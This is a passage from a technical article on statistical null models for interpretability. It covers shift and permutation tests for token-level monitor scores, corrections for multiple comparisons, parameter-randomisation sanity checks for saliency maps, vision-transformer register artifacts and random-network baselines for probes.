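To avoid wrapping, the analyst drops *r* tokens of annotation from each end of the text and slides the scores by up to *r* tokens in either direction, so the remaining annotation always lines up with real scores. *B* is the number of shifts, including the zero shift, that give a *D* at least as large as the unshifted one. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if *B*/(*r* + 1) is 0.05 or less. Harris (2020, *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*) and Yuan and Shou (2024,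 *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*) developed this test independently.

With *r* = 19, the unshifted position has to score higher than all 38 others. Among any 20 consecutive positions, at most one can score higher than every other position within 19 steps of it. If the scores are stationary, every position has the same chance of doing so, and that chance is at most 1/20. In Harris's simulations, the test gave false positives for 2.7 and 2.9 percent of unrelated pairs, depending on the type of signal, and detected 100 and 89 percent of related pairs.

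Smoothing makes this test harder to use on a monitor. A 16-token average lags, so even if the raw scores rise exactly where the span begins, the smoothed scores fit best when shifted back seven or eight tokens. All 16 shifts from 0 to 15 then fit at least as well as no shift, so *B* = 16, *r* must be at least 319, and the test discards 638 tokens of annotation. It is better to undo the delay first, as long as the analyst calculates it from the smoothing formula and doesn't tune it on the scores being tested.

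#### Block permutation

1. Cut the scores into consecutive blocks of, say, 50 tokens.
2. Shuffle the blocks, but leave the order inside each block alone.
3. Join the blocks into a new series.

Shuffling blocks of tokens keeps the smoothness inside each block and destroys any trend across the text. Yuan and Shou point out that the joins between blocks make the test inexact. With 50-token blocks, a fifth of all pairs of tokens ten places apart straddle a join and lose their relation. Longer blocks create fewer joins but leave fewer blocks to shuffle, and a 400-token text has only eight blocks even at 50 tokens each.

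#### Phase randomisation

1. Use a Fourier transform to write the scores as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (its starting point).
2. Give every wave a new random phase, but keep its strength.
3. Add the waves up again.

The result has the same mean and variance as the original, and the same autocorrelation if the end of the text is treated as joined to its beginning, but it doesn't keep the original's shape. If a monitor's score stays near zero apart from two sharp peaks, the surrogates will fluctuate from start to finish. Yuan and Shou explain that the method is valid for stationary series whose values are jointly normal, which few token scores would be.

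Drift is also a problem for token sequences. Harris found that the surrogates were rougher than the originals, because the gap between the last and first values turns into fast ripples across the whole series. The analyst cannot randomise the annotation instead, because the result would no longer consist of zeros and ones.

#### Annotations from another text

1. Collect texts of similar length, annotated by the same rules.
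2. Compute *D* for each text with its own annotation, and average the results.
3. Shuffle the annotations among the texts and compute the average again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times.

If only one text is of interest, its annotation can be paired with scores from other texts. Either version leaves both series intact, including any drift, and breaks only the link between them, as SPICE does with brain maps. Harris calls the method session permutation when the series are recordings from different sessions. Of the ten methods he examined, only this one and one other did not produce nonsense correlations. He recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings.

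*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) shows how much the choice of null can matter. Many studies had reported neurons that encode how rewarding an animal expects an action to be. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, and the standard analysis classified 42 percent of them as encoding such a value. Neither doubling the length of the experiment nor using a published remedy that shuffles the data within each block of trials helped.

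In real recordings, 32 percent of neurons passed the standard test, but only 3.6 percent passed when each neuron had to match its own session better than other sessions. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later reply whose title states the opposite conclusion, accepts that slow changes in both series make a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate.

Pairing across texts can still mislead if the texts come from different sources. Suppose harmful passages come late in one model's answers, where the monitor's scores tend to climb, and early in another model's answers, where the scores tend to fall. Correct pairs will then match better than shuffled ones even if the monitor's scores don't depend on harm. Shuffling only among answers from the same model would prevent this. It is also safer to group texts by length, because a span at token 380 has no counterpart in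 a 250-token text, and stretching the shorter text would change its autocorrelation.

Harris's other reliable method requires the experimenter to have generated one of the series at random. Planted passages meet this condition if the researcher chose where to insert them at random. The researcher can then build the null distribution by drawing new places by the same rule and computing *D* as though the passage had been there. A small p-value means only that the scores respond to the insertion, so the harmless control insertions are still necessary.

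### Why text is harder than cortex

In many language models, the first token has far larger activations than any other, and the special markers between turns can also be unusual. Suppose a probe gives the first of 400 tokens a score of 40 while the others stay close to zero. Of the 400 possible circular shifts, 30 place that token inside a 30-token annotated span and raise the span's average by about 1.3. A real difference of 1 would therefore have a p-value of at least 0.075. Removing such tokens before the test solves this problem, provided that the annotation never includes them.

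Drift is harder to remove. Scores can climb simply because the context is growing, and they can stay high long after a harmful passage has ended. Both effects violate stationarity, which circular shifts, block permutation and phase randomisation all assume in some form. Cortical maps violate it too, but context doesn't accumulate across them in one direction as it does along a token sequence.

Annotated spans also differ in vocabulary from the rest of the text. In answers about explosives, the annotated spans contain more chemical names and quantities, while the rest contains more greetings and linking phrases. A probe that detects only vocabulary would therefore show a real match with the annotation under all four nulls. Testing whether a probe detects anything else requires a null that also preserves vocabulary.

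Holding out part of the same text doesn't prevent a token-level probe from appearing to predict unrelated signals. When Harris trained predictors on some time points and tested them on others chosen at random, they seemed to predict unrelated signals in 100 percent of simulations. When long continuous stretches were held out instead, this still happened in 54 percent of simulations for one kind of signal and 92 percent for another. A token-level probe therefore needs separate texts for training and testing.

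### Matching position and words

Harris and Miller (2023) address a related problem in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*. In many experiments, what an animal sees next depends on what it has just done. A researcher can't simply draw a new random sequence of stimuli, so their tests randomise conditionally. By analogy, a null for text can randomise the link between scores and annotation while keeping position or vocabulary fixed.

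Position is easier to handle. If the annotation stays at tokens 361 to 390 and the scores come from other texts, the null distribution already includes the typical rise in scores towards the end. Another option is to average the scores at each position over many texts and subtract that average before a shift test. This removes only the drift that the texts share, so a text whose scores climb at a different rate will still drift afterwards.

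For words, the procedure could be:

1. For every word, average its raw score in passages that the experts left unmarked, preferably in texts on the same subject.
2. Subtract that average from each occurrence of the word in the annotated texts.
3. Smooth the remainders with the monitor's own formula.
4. Shuffle the annotations among the texts, as before, but use the remainders in place of the scores.

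A word's remainder is its score minus its average score in unmarked passages. If "detonate" averages 2.1 in those passages and scores 2.4 inside a span, its remainder is 0.3. A detector that responds only to vocabulary leaves remainders close to zero everywhere and fails the test. Replacing each word in the span with a random occurrence of the same word elsewhere and averaging those scores is simpler, but it makes the p-value too small, because scores drawn from separate places are nearly independent and their averages vary too little.

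This null can be too strict when a word occurs almost exclusively in harmful passages. Step 1 then has little to average, and subtracting the word's score removes information that the monitor can legitimately use. Passing the test shows that a monitor responds to more than isolated words. A monitor that fails may still be useful, but its highlights are no better than a list of suspicious terms.

### An invented example

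In this invented example, a monitor smooths its scores heavily, and the smoothed score rises by 0.001 per token across a 400-token answer, from 0.001 to 0.400. Experts have underlined tokens 361 to 390. The average score is 0.376 inside the span and 0.186 outside, so *D* is 0.189. The score climbs at the same rate before, during and after the span, so the monitor did not react to it.

| Null | p-value |
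|---|---|
| Shuffled tokens (999 shuffles) | 0.001 |
| Blocks of 25 tokens | 0.008 |
| Circular shifts (all 400 positions) | 0.03 |
| Blocks of 50 tokens | 0.125 |
| Scores from 199 other answers | 0.32 |

Shuffling single tokens gives *D* a standard deviation of 0.022, so the observed value is more than eight standard deviations from zero. But this calculation assumes that the 400 values are independent, and they aren't, because they lie on a straight line.

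Circular shifts keep the line intact except at the seam, where its end joins its start. The span's average score is at least 0.3755 in only 11 of the 400 positions, all near the end, so *p* = 11/400. Under this null, high scores are equally likely at every position in the text, but here the end always has the highest scores.

The two block sizes give different results because block size determines how often a shuffle produces a *D* as large as the observed value. With 50-token blocks, the whole span lies within the last block. *D* is that large whenever this block stays in place, which happens in one of eight arrangements, so *p* can't be lower than 0.125. With 25-token blocks, the span covers parts of the last two blocks. *D* is that large only if those two blocks stay in the last two places, in either order, which happens in one of 120 arrangements. Halving the block size turns a clearly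 non-significant result into a significant one.

The last row uses the same monitor's scores for tokens 361 to 390 in 199 other answers of about 400 tokens. In 63 of these answers, the difference between those tokens and the rest is at least 0.189, so *p* = (1 + 63)/200. Late tokens often score this much higher than the rest, whether or not they are underlined.

Sliding the scores without wrapping also gives the right answer. The scores lie on a straight line, so sliding them only adds a constant to each one. All 39 shifts with *r* = 19 therefore give the same *D*, and *B*/(*r* + 1) is 39/20. This result isn't guaranteed in general, because the scores aren't stationary.

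### Testing every token

The tests so far give one result for a text whose spans are already known. A reviewer who wants to find which tokens are suspicious must instead test every token, for example by comparing each token's score with the scores at the same position in 199 harmless texts.

In a harmless text of 1,000 tokens, testing each token at the 0.05 level flags 50 tokens on average. Smoothing doesn't change that average, but it groups the false flags into runs that look like flagged passages.

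The best-known demonstration of this problem is the brain scan that gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* its title. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and rest, with a significance cut-off of 0.001 and a minimum cluster size of three voxels. Sixteen voxels were significant, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

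At that cut-off, we would expect about eight false positives from the number of tests alone. Smoothing makes false positives clump, so 16 is not especially surprising. Bennett and colleagues also didn't correct for autocorrelation over time, which may have added some false positives. After they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at a cut-off of 0.25. The journal version of the salmon study reports that only 193 of 260 comparable studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for the number of tests.

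The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests. For 1,000 tokens, a cut-off of 0.05 becomes 0.00005, so a Monte Carlo test needs at least 19,999 null series before any token can reach significance. The correction is also stricter than necessary when neighbouring scores are similar, because the 1,000 tests are then not independent.

#### The maximum statistic

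The maximum-statistic correction takes smoothness into account:

1. Put the scores at every position on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation at that position in harmless texts.
2. Record the single highest value in each harmless text.
3. Flag a token in the new text only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of those maxima.

A harmless text then has about a 5 percent chance of receiving any flag. If the scores are smooth, the maxima are lower, which lowers the threshold automatically. The null series have to come from other texts, because shifting or shuffling a text's own scores leaves their maximum unchanged.

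#### Clusters

Weak but sustained differences can miss the threshold at every single token. Cluster tests add up the evidence from neighbouring tokens instead. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, describe one for recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. It would suit text in which two sets of answers line up token by token, such as Bajwa and Poesio's honest and deceptive versions of the same sentences:

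1. Compute a *t*-value at every token for the difference between the two sets.
2. Select the tokens whose *t*-value exceeds a threshold, such as 2.
3. Join neighbouring selected tokens into clusters.
4. Add up the *t*-values in each cluster, and keep the largest sum.
5. Randomly swap the labels of whole answers, repeat steps 1 to 4, and build a null distribution of the largest sums.

Three neighbouring tokens with *t*-values of 2.5, 3.1 and 2.8 form a cluster with a sum of 8.4, more than a lone token with a *t*-value of 4. When the answers come in pairs, the labels should be swapped within each pair. The test relabels whole answers, so every surrogate keeps their autocorrelation. Maris and Oostenveld explain that the threshold doesn't affect the false positive rate but does affect what the test can detect. A high threshold misses weak, long-lasting differences.

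#### The borders of a cluster

As Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) explain in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data...*, a significant cluster does not establish that the difference starts at the cluster's first token and ends at its last. The test's null hypothesis is that the two sets do not differ anywhere, so rejecting it means only that they differ somewhere.

The extent of a cluster also depends on choices unrelated to the text. According to *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test*, a guide from the FieldTrip toolbox for analysing such recordings, a stricter threshold makes the cluster smaller, and more data can make an effect seem to start earlier. A monitor's smoothing would also move the cluster's borders.

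Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, measured how far off estimated borders can be. He simulated signals that began at 160 milliseconds, sampled them every 2 milliseconds, and took the first significant point as the estimated start. With cluster sums, the typical estimate was 34 milliseconds late, or 17 samples. With the maximum statistic, which, unlike cluster sums, controls errors at each point, it was 44 milliseconds late. A popular method that limits the proportion of false positives among significant points was typically only 22 milliseconds late, but its estimate was too early in 32 percent of simulations.

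Rousselet argues that none of these methods tests for a start, which is a change from no effect to a sustained effect, because a series of separate tests never directly examines that change. An algorithm that searches for change points in the series of *t*-values did better overall, with a typical delay of 24 milliseconds and much less variation than the method that limits the share of false flags. He also recommends resampling both participants and trials to get a confidence interval for the start. For a monitor, that would mean resampling texts and reporting a range of tokens in which the difference probably begins.

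## Randomising the model to test saliency maps

The surrogate tests address claim (c) from the first section, that a pattern matches another map or annotation more closely than expected by chance. To test claim (b), that the pattern depends on what the network learned, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones and check whether the pattern changes. This method, called parameter randomisation, is best known as a test of saliency maps.

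### Making a map from gradients

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the network's score for a class, such as "dog", would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Software computes it by working backwards from the network's output to its input. Other methods modify this calculation. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of images that fade from a blank baseline to the real image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the real image and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each step backwards through the network. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one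 from guided backpropagation.

For example, if a network computes 3*x*<sub>1</sub> - 2*x*<sub>2</sub>, its gradient is (3, -2) for every input. For the input (0.1, 1), gradient × input is (0.3, -2).

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests. The first randomises the weights layer by layer:

1. Compute an image's saliency map with the trained network.
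2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, and continue down to the input.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They applied this to Inception v3, a large image classifier, in 17 stages, and to smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing. They used four measures of similarity between maps. The first two are Spearman's rank correlations, one on signed scores and one on absolute values, which show how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

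The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, a bird was still recognisable in the maps after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation of their absolute values stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

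In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until its predictions matched more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising, so its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a digit, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape clearly. This test requires another training run, but a trained network is a more realistic null model than a random one.

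### How an untrained network finds edges

An edge detector highlights abrupt changes in brightness and involves no training. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They explain the resemblance using a very small network that slides one filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the filter has the random weights 0.5, -1 and 0.2, and a long row of pixels changes abruptly from 1 to 5. The filter gives 0.5 - 1 + 0.2 = -0.3 in the dark part and -1.5 in the bright part, and both become zero. The only positive result is at the last dark pixel, where the filter gives 0.5 - 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 0.5, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the three pixels around the edge. With other random weights, the flat areas might have a nonzero gradient, but it would be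 uniform, and the edge could still stand out.

Multiplying by the input also puts the image into the map. Suppose 80 percent of an image's pixels are black (0) and the rest are white (1). If we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients from a bell curve centred on zero, the products have an expected correlation of zero. But their absolute values correlate at about 0.58, because both products are zero at every black pixel. This explains why integrated gradients could pass on signed scores and fail on absolute ones. Brain scans, which are nearly black outside the head, would have the same problem.

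### Noise as a way to pass

For several years, researchers used these tests to rank saliency methods, on the view that a greater change after randomisation meant a better method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show why this doesn't work. For two maps *A* and *B*, the SSIM of a patch is

(2μ<sub>A</sub>μ<sub>B</sub> + *C*<sub>1</sub>) / (μ<sub>A</sub>² + μ<sub>B</sub>² + *C*<sub>1</sub>) × (2σ<sub>AB</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + *C*<sub>2</sub>)

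where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ<sub>AB</sub> the covariance, and *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are constants. If the covariance can't be negative, the lowest possible score occurs when it is zero. A saliency method that returned pure noise would have zero covariance on average and would therefore get the best possible result.

Adding noise to an informative map also improves its result on the randomisation test. Suppose the maps before and after randomisation have equal means, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. Ignoring the constants, their SSIM is 0.6. If we add independent noise with a variance of 3 to each, the covariance is still 0.6 but the variances rise to 4, so the SSIM falls to 0.15. The method now seems to depend far more on the trained weights, although only the noise has changed.

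Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps. For two unrelated maps with means near zero, this squared difference is 2. In their experiments, gradients and integrated gradients gave values close to 2, which suggests that noise contributed to the good results of these methods. Gradients in deep networks are known to fluctuate much like noise from one input to the next.

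### What stays after the top layers become random

Randomising from the output down also leaves much of the network intact until the last stages. Binder and colleagues split the network into lower layers φ, which still have their trained weights, and upper layers *g*, which are random. The output is *g*(φ(*x*)). If φ doesn't respond to some pixel, no choice of *g* can make the output respond to it, so a correct map should give that pixel zero both before and after randomisation.

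They demonstrated this on VGG-16, another image classifier, by keeping the first 12 layers and randomising the rest with five seeds. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution. In the saliency maps, the outlines of a fish and a golf ball stayed prominent, and a lake and some grass stayed unimportant.

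Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose a neuron receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. The weights are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

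1/2 - arctan(10)/π

or about 3 percent. If the weak group has four times as many inputs, the limit rises to about 6 percent. The image regions with strong activations in φ will therefore usually dominate the map whatever happens above them.

Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original ones. The saliency map hardly changed either, which was correct because the network's behaviour had hardly changed.

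### Rankings that disagree

If a saliency method is good, covering the pixels it marks as important should lower the network's confidence quickly. Binder and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images and three networks by replacing up to 30 of the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did much better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below those three.

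This is good evidence that the two tests measure different things, but weaker evidence that guided backpropagation describes what a network learned. Blurring removes edges and leaves flat areas almost unchanged, so a plain edge detector might also have done well, but the comparison did not include one. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that covering regions creates unrealistic images and that the results depend on how the regions are covered, a general weakness of deletion tests.

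They accept that a change in the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, and not to rank methods that pass.

The result can also depend on the task. If each training image contains a single object on an empty background, maps from very different networks will all highlight the object. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version of the test, which guided backpropagation passes. This version combines several objects or parts of objects in one image, so that a trained network's output should depend more on some places than others.

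### Averaging out noise and measuring complexity

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes to the randomisation test. The first is to average the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the image, for both the trained and the randomised network, before comparing them. They recommend 50 copies because the results changed little beyond that number. The second is to randomise the network from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers cannot carry the image's structure into the random ones.

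Averaging made gradient-based methods look worse, as the argument about noise predicts, and barely affected guided backpropagation. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise of this kind explains a small part of the gap.

The other repair doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy

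*H* = -Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of pixels in bin *i*. The result is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

(*H*<sub>random</sub> - *H*<sub>trained</sub>) / *H*<sub>trained</sub>

For example, if the trained network's map has 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent of its pixels in four bins, its entropy is about 0.59. If randomisation changes those shares to 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the entropy rises to about 1.28, a relative rise of about 1.2. A map of pure noise already has high entropy, so randomisation can't raise it much.

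This calculation needs only two maps per image, and it changed the rankings considerably. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Random maps did worse than under the original test, as they should, although in some settings relevance propagation, GradCAM or SmoothGrad did slightly worse than random maps. No method was best across all the networks and datasets.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test was, by checking whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and saliency methods, the entropy test scored highest in nine and the averaging test in seven. The improvement over the original test was modest, with mean scores of about 0.65 for entropy, 0.62 for averaging and 0.61 for the original.

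For anyone interested in location, a more serious drawback of the entropy test is that moving a map's scores to different pixels leaves the entropy unchanged. After randomisation, a map could therefore highlight a completely different part of the image with no rise in entropy, or keep its pattern and show a large rise.

### Text models

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues repeated the weight test on Inception and on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input.

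On images, maps made without the multiplication looked random from the third stage of randomisation, and their SSIM was about half that of maps made with it. On text, both versions changed as soon as the top layer was randomised, and their typical cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero.

The researchers attribute the difference to how each model represents its input. A pixel's value is meaningful by itself, and neighbouring pixels form visible shapes. A token enters the model as an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and the token's importance is the sum of those numbers' scores. Under random weights, positive and negative scores largely cancel, so the sums retain little of the input's structure.

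This explanation is plausible, but the contrast also depends on the measure, since they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Their appendix reports signed rank correlations for both, and these fell close to zero for images as well as for text. The text results also come from one small classifier and only about ten sentences. These results are some evidence that token attributions don't just reflect the input, but they can't replace a test of a particular monitor. Newer work on language models may use other checks. *XU-RS* (2026), for instance, masks the highest-ranked token and compares the effect with that of masking random tokens.

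### How the choice of measure decides the result

Recent papers on image models still report randomisation tests, and some show that the outcome can depend heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes each as a token. After full randomisation, the model's built-in importance map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, which looks like a clear failure by that measure. But the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance.

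Cosine similarity is misleading here because the scores are all positive and vary little. Two unrelated maps with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of 1/1.04, or about 0.96. Subtracting each map's mean first would bring it to about zero.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, after which one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because Binder and colleagues criticised it, and reports the rank correlation of absolute values instead. This doesn't solve the problem, because noise also lowers rank correlations and absolute values preserve the shape of the input.

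The result also depends on how many layers are randomised. *GeoXplain* (2026) tested maps for Aurora, a weather forecasting model, and found that they collapsed completely only when randomisation reached the encoder and the layer that turns weather data into tokens. This fits the argument that trained lower layers preserve much of a map. With two vision transformers, the maps changed earlier. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), similarity dropped and then levelled off as more layers were randomised, and *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows maps that randomisation visibly destroyed.

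### What a pass or a failure supports

If a saliency map stays the same when every weight in the network is randomised, it can't show what the network learned. Before concluding this, the researcher should check that the randomisation included the lower layers, that the network's output changed, and that the comparison used signed scores if the sign is meaningful. A map that fails this test may still show something about the input or the architecture. For example, an outline of the brain's ventricles is useful to a radiologist even if an untrained network could produce it, but it isn't evidence that the trained network uses the ventricles to predict age.

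Passing the test shows only that the map is sensitive to the weights. A program that filled the map with random numbers, using the weights as the seed, would produce a completely different map after every randomisation, so it would pass without explaining anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests necessary but not sufficient.

If experts have outlined the relevant part of an image, the researcher can use a test statistic that doesn't favour noise: how well the map matches the outline. The researcher measures this for the trained network and for 99 copies with random weights. If no random copy matches as well as the trained network, the Monte Carlo formula gives *p* = 1/100. A method that returns noise would match the outline equally badly with any weights, so it would rarely give a small p-value. An edge detector would produce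 the same match all 100 times, which gives *p* = 1. A small p-value would support claim (b) for the part of the pattern that matches the outline, but the network could still be responding to something that merely occurs there.

### Bright patches in empty background

Vision transformers have a well-known artifact that depends on learned weights and would therefore pass a randomisation test. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found it in DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. They measured the norm of each patch's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares). In the largest model, most norms were below 100, but about 2 percent were above 150, often around ten times the usual size. On a map, these patches appear as isolated bright spots, mostly in uniform background such as sky.

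The spots appeared only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. A network with random weights would presumably not have them, so claim (b) holds. But the spots reveal little about the patches where they appear. A linear classifier could identify a normal patch's position in the image 41.7 percent of the time, but only 22.8 percent of the time for an outlier patch, where a spot appears. Outliers were much more useful for classifying the whole image. On a set of aircraft photos, a classifier was right 79.1 percent of the time when given one outlier and 17.1 percent when given one normal patch. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the entire image.

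Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in another model, OpenCLIP, to fewer than ten neurons. They could move the outliers to any patch, and arrange them in the shape of a heart, by changing where these neurons were active. Switching the neurons off lowered the model's accuracy by about 20 percent. The model therefore needs the outliers, but not in any particular place.

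Outlier patches can distort the scores of any probe that scores patches individually. If an outlier patch's activations point in the same direction as a normal patch's but are ten times as large, a linear probe's weighted sum is also ten times as large. The probe could then respond strongly to an empty corner of the image. The unusually large activations at the first token of a text can distort token scores in the same way.

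Darcet and colleagues trained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The outliers then disappeared from the patches. A method for finding objects in images without labels improved from 35.3 to 55.4 percent on one dataset with DINOv2, though it got slightly worse with OpenCLIP. Jiang and colleagues obtained similarly clean maps without retraining, by adding one blank token and moving the outliers there.

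Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed most of the original findings but also found outliers in smaller models. They point out that attention maps, which show how much the model draws on each patch, can have bright spots where the norms are ordinary, so checking the norms is not enough to rule out artifacts in an attention map. They consider the underlying cause to be still unknown.

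Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute a related problem to global labels. They scored each patch by its similarity to the class token, an extra token that summarises the image, and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside a box around the labelled object. It did in 68.4 percent of images for a ResNet, but in only 42.7 percent for a vision transformer and 41.5 percent for one with registers. Removing more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce the transformer's accuracy, while removing low-scoring patches reduced it sharply, so the scores were close to the reverse of the patches' importance to the classification.

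Their explanation is that an image-level label doesn't specify where the object is, and attention lets the network copy information about the object into the more numerous background patches. Restricting attention to small windows in a smaller model raised the share of correctly placed peaks from 50.1 to 59.8 percent, but lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. This supports the attention part of the explanation. The role of the labels is less certain, because the share of correctly placed peaks was already low at the earliest stage of training, at about 42 percent, and rose only to about 44 percent as accuracy improved. Computing the same scores with the network's random starting weights would show how much of the background bias existed before it saw any labels.

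## Random baselines for probes and sparse autoencoders

A gradient map depends only on the network and the input, but a probe is also trained on the network's activations. A probe can learn something even from a random network, so a researcher testing one must choose whether to randomise the labels, the network or the task.

### Choosing a null for a probe

Suppose a linear probe uses a language model's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researcher can retrain the probe many times, each time shuffling the labels among the reviews. If the original probe is more accurate on new reviews than nearly all the probes trained on shuffled labels, the activations contain information about sentiment. If the data include several passages from the same review, those passages should share a label in every shuffle, because shuffling them separately would treat related examples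 as independent.

To test whether the language model's training affected the result, which shuffled labels can't show, the researcher randomises the model's weights and trains a new probe on the real labels. The tests of saliency maps also randomise the weights.

A probe may also learn much of the task itself rather than read the answers from the language model's representations. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. They gave each word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for "dog" and 2 for "ran", and trained the probe to predict it wherever the word occurred. The language model can't have learned these labels, so high accuracy means that the probe can memorise words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a large probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on arbitrary labels, its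 selectivity is only 5 points. A linear probe that scores 95 and 70 percent has a selectivity of 25 points, so its slightly lower accuracy on parts of speech is better evidence about the model. Control tasks would also suit token monitors, since a probe that can memorise arbitrary labels can also memorise a list of alarming words.

| Null | What stays the same | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
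| Shuffled labels | Trained network, texts | The activations contain information about the label |
| Random weights throughout | Architecture, texts, labels | Training the network made the label easier to predict |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | Learned word vectors, texts, labels | The trained layers added something to the word vectors |
| Arbitrary label for each word | Trained network, texts, type of probe | The probe does more than memorise words |

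### What a random network passes on

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses BERT to show the difference between these nulls. The researchers set all its weights randomly, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe still predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A probe can work on a random network because such a network preserves a lot of information about which words occurred. The standard version of BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. If we scale two random lists of this size to length 1, their dot product is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04. If a network simply gives each word its own random list of this kind and adds the lists up, a probe can use the list for "wonderful" minus the list for "terrible" as its weights. "Wonderful" then scores about 1, "terrible" about -1, and any other word typically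 about 0.05 above or below zero. In a 100-word review, the other words' scores add up to an error of about 0.5, so a single "wonderful" will usually make the total positive.

This probe would easily beat the shuffled-label baseline, because "wonderful" occurs more often in positive reviews, but it would do no better than probes on other random networks. A heatmap of its token scores would highlight "wonderful" and "terrible" and look convincing, although the network has learned nothing. The pattern contains real information about the text, but claim (b), that it depends on what the network learned, is false.

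### Testing a probe against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a test by putting the probes' accuracies into the Monte Carlo formula from the first section.

In the sentiment experiment, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences at every layer of pretrained BERT and of 20 random copies. Every pretrained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random copies.

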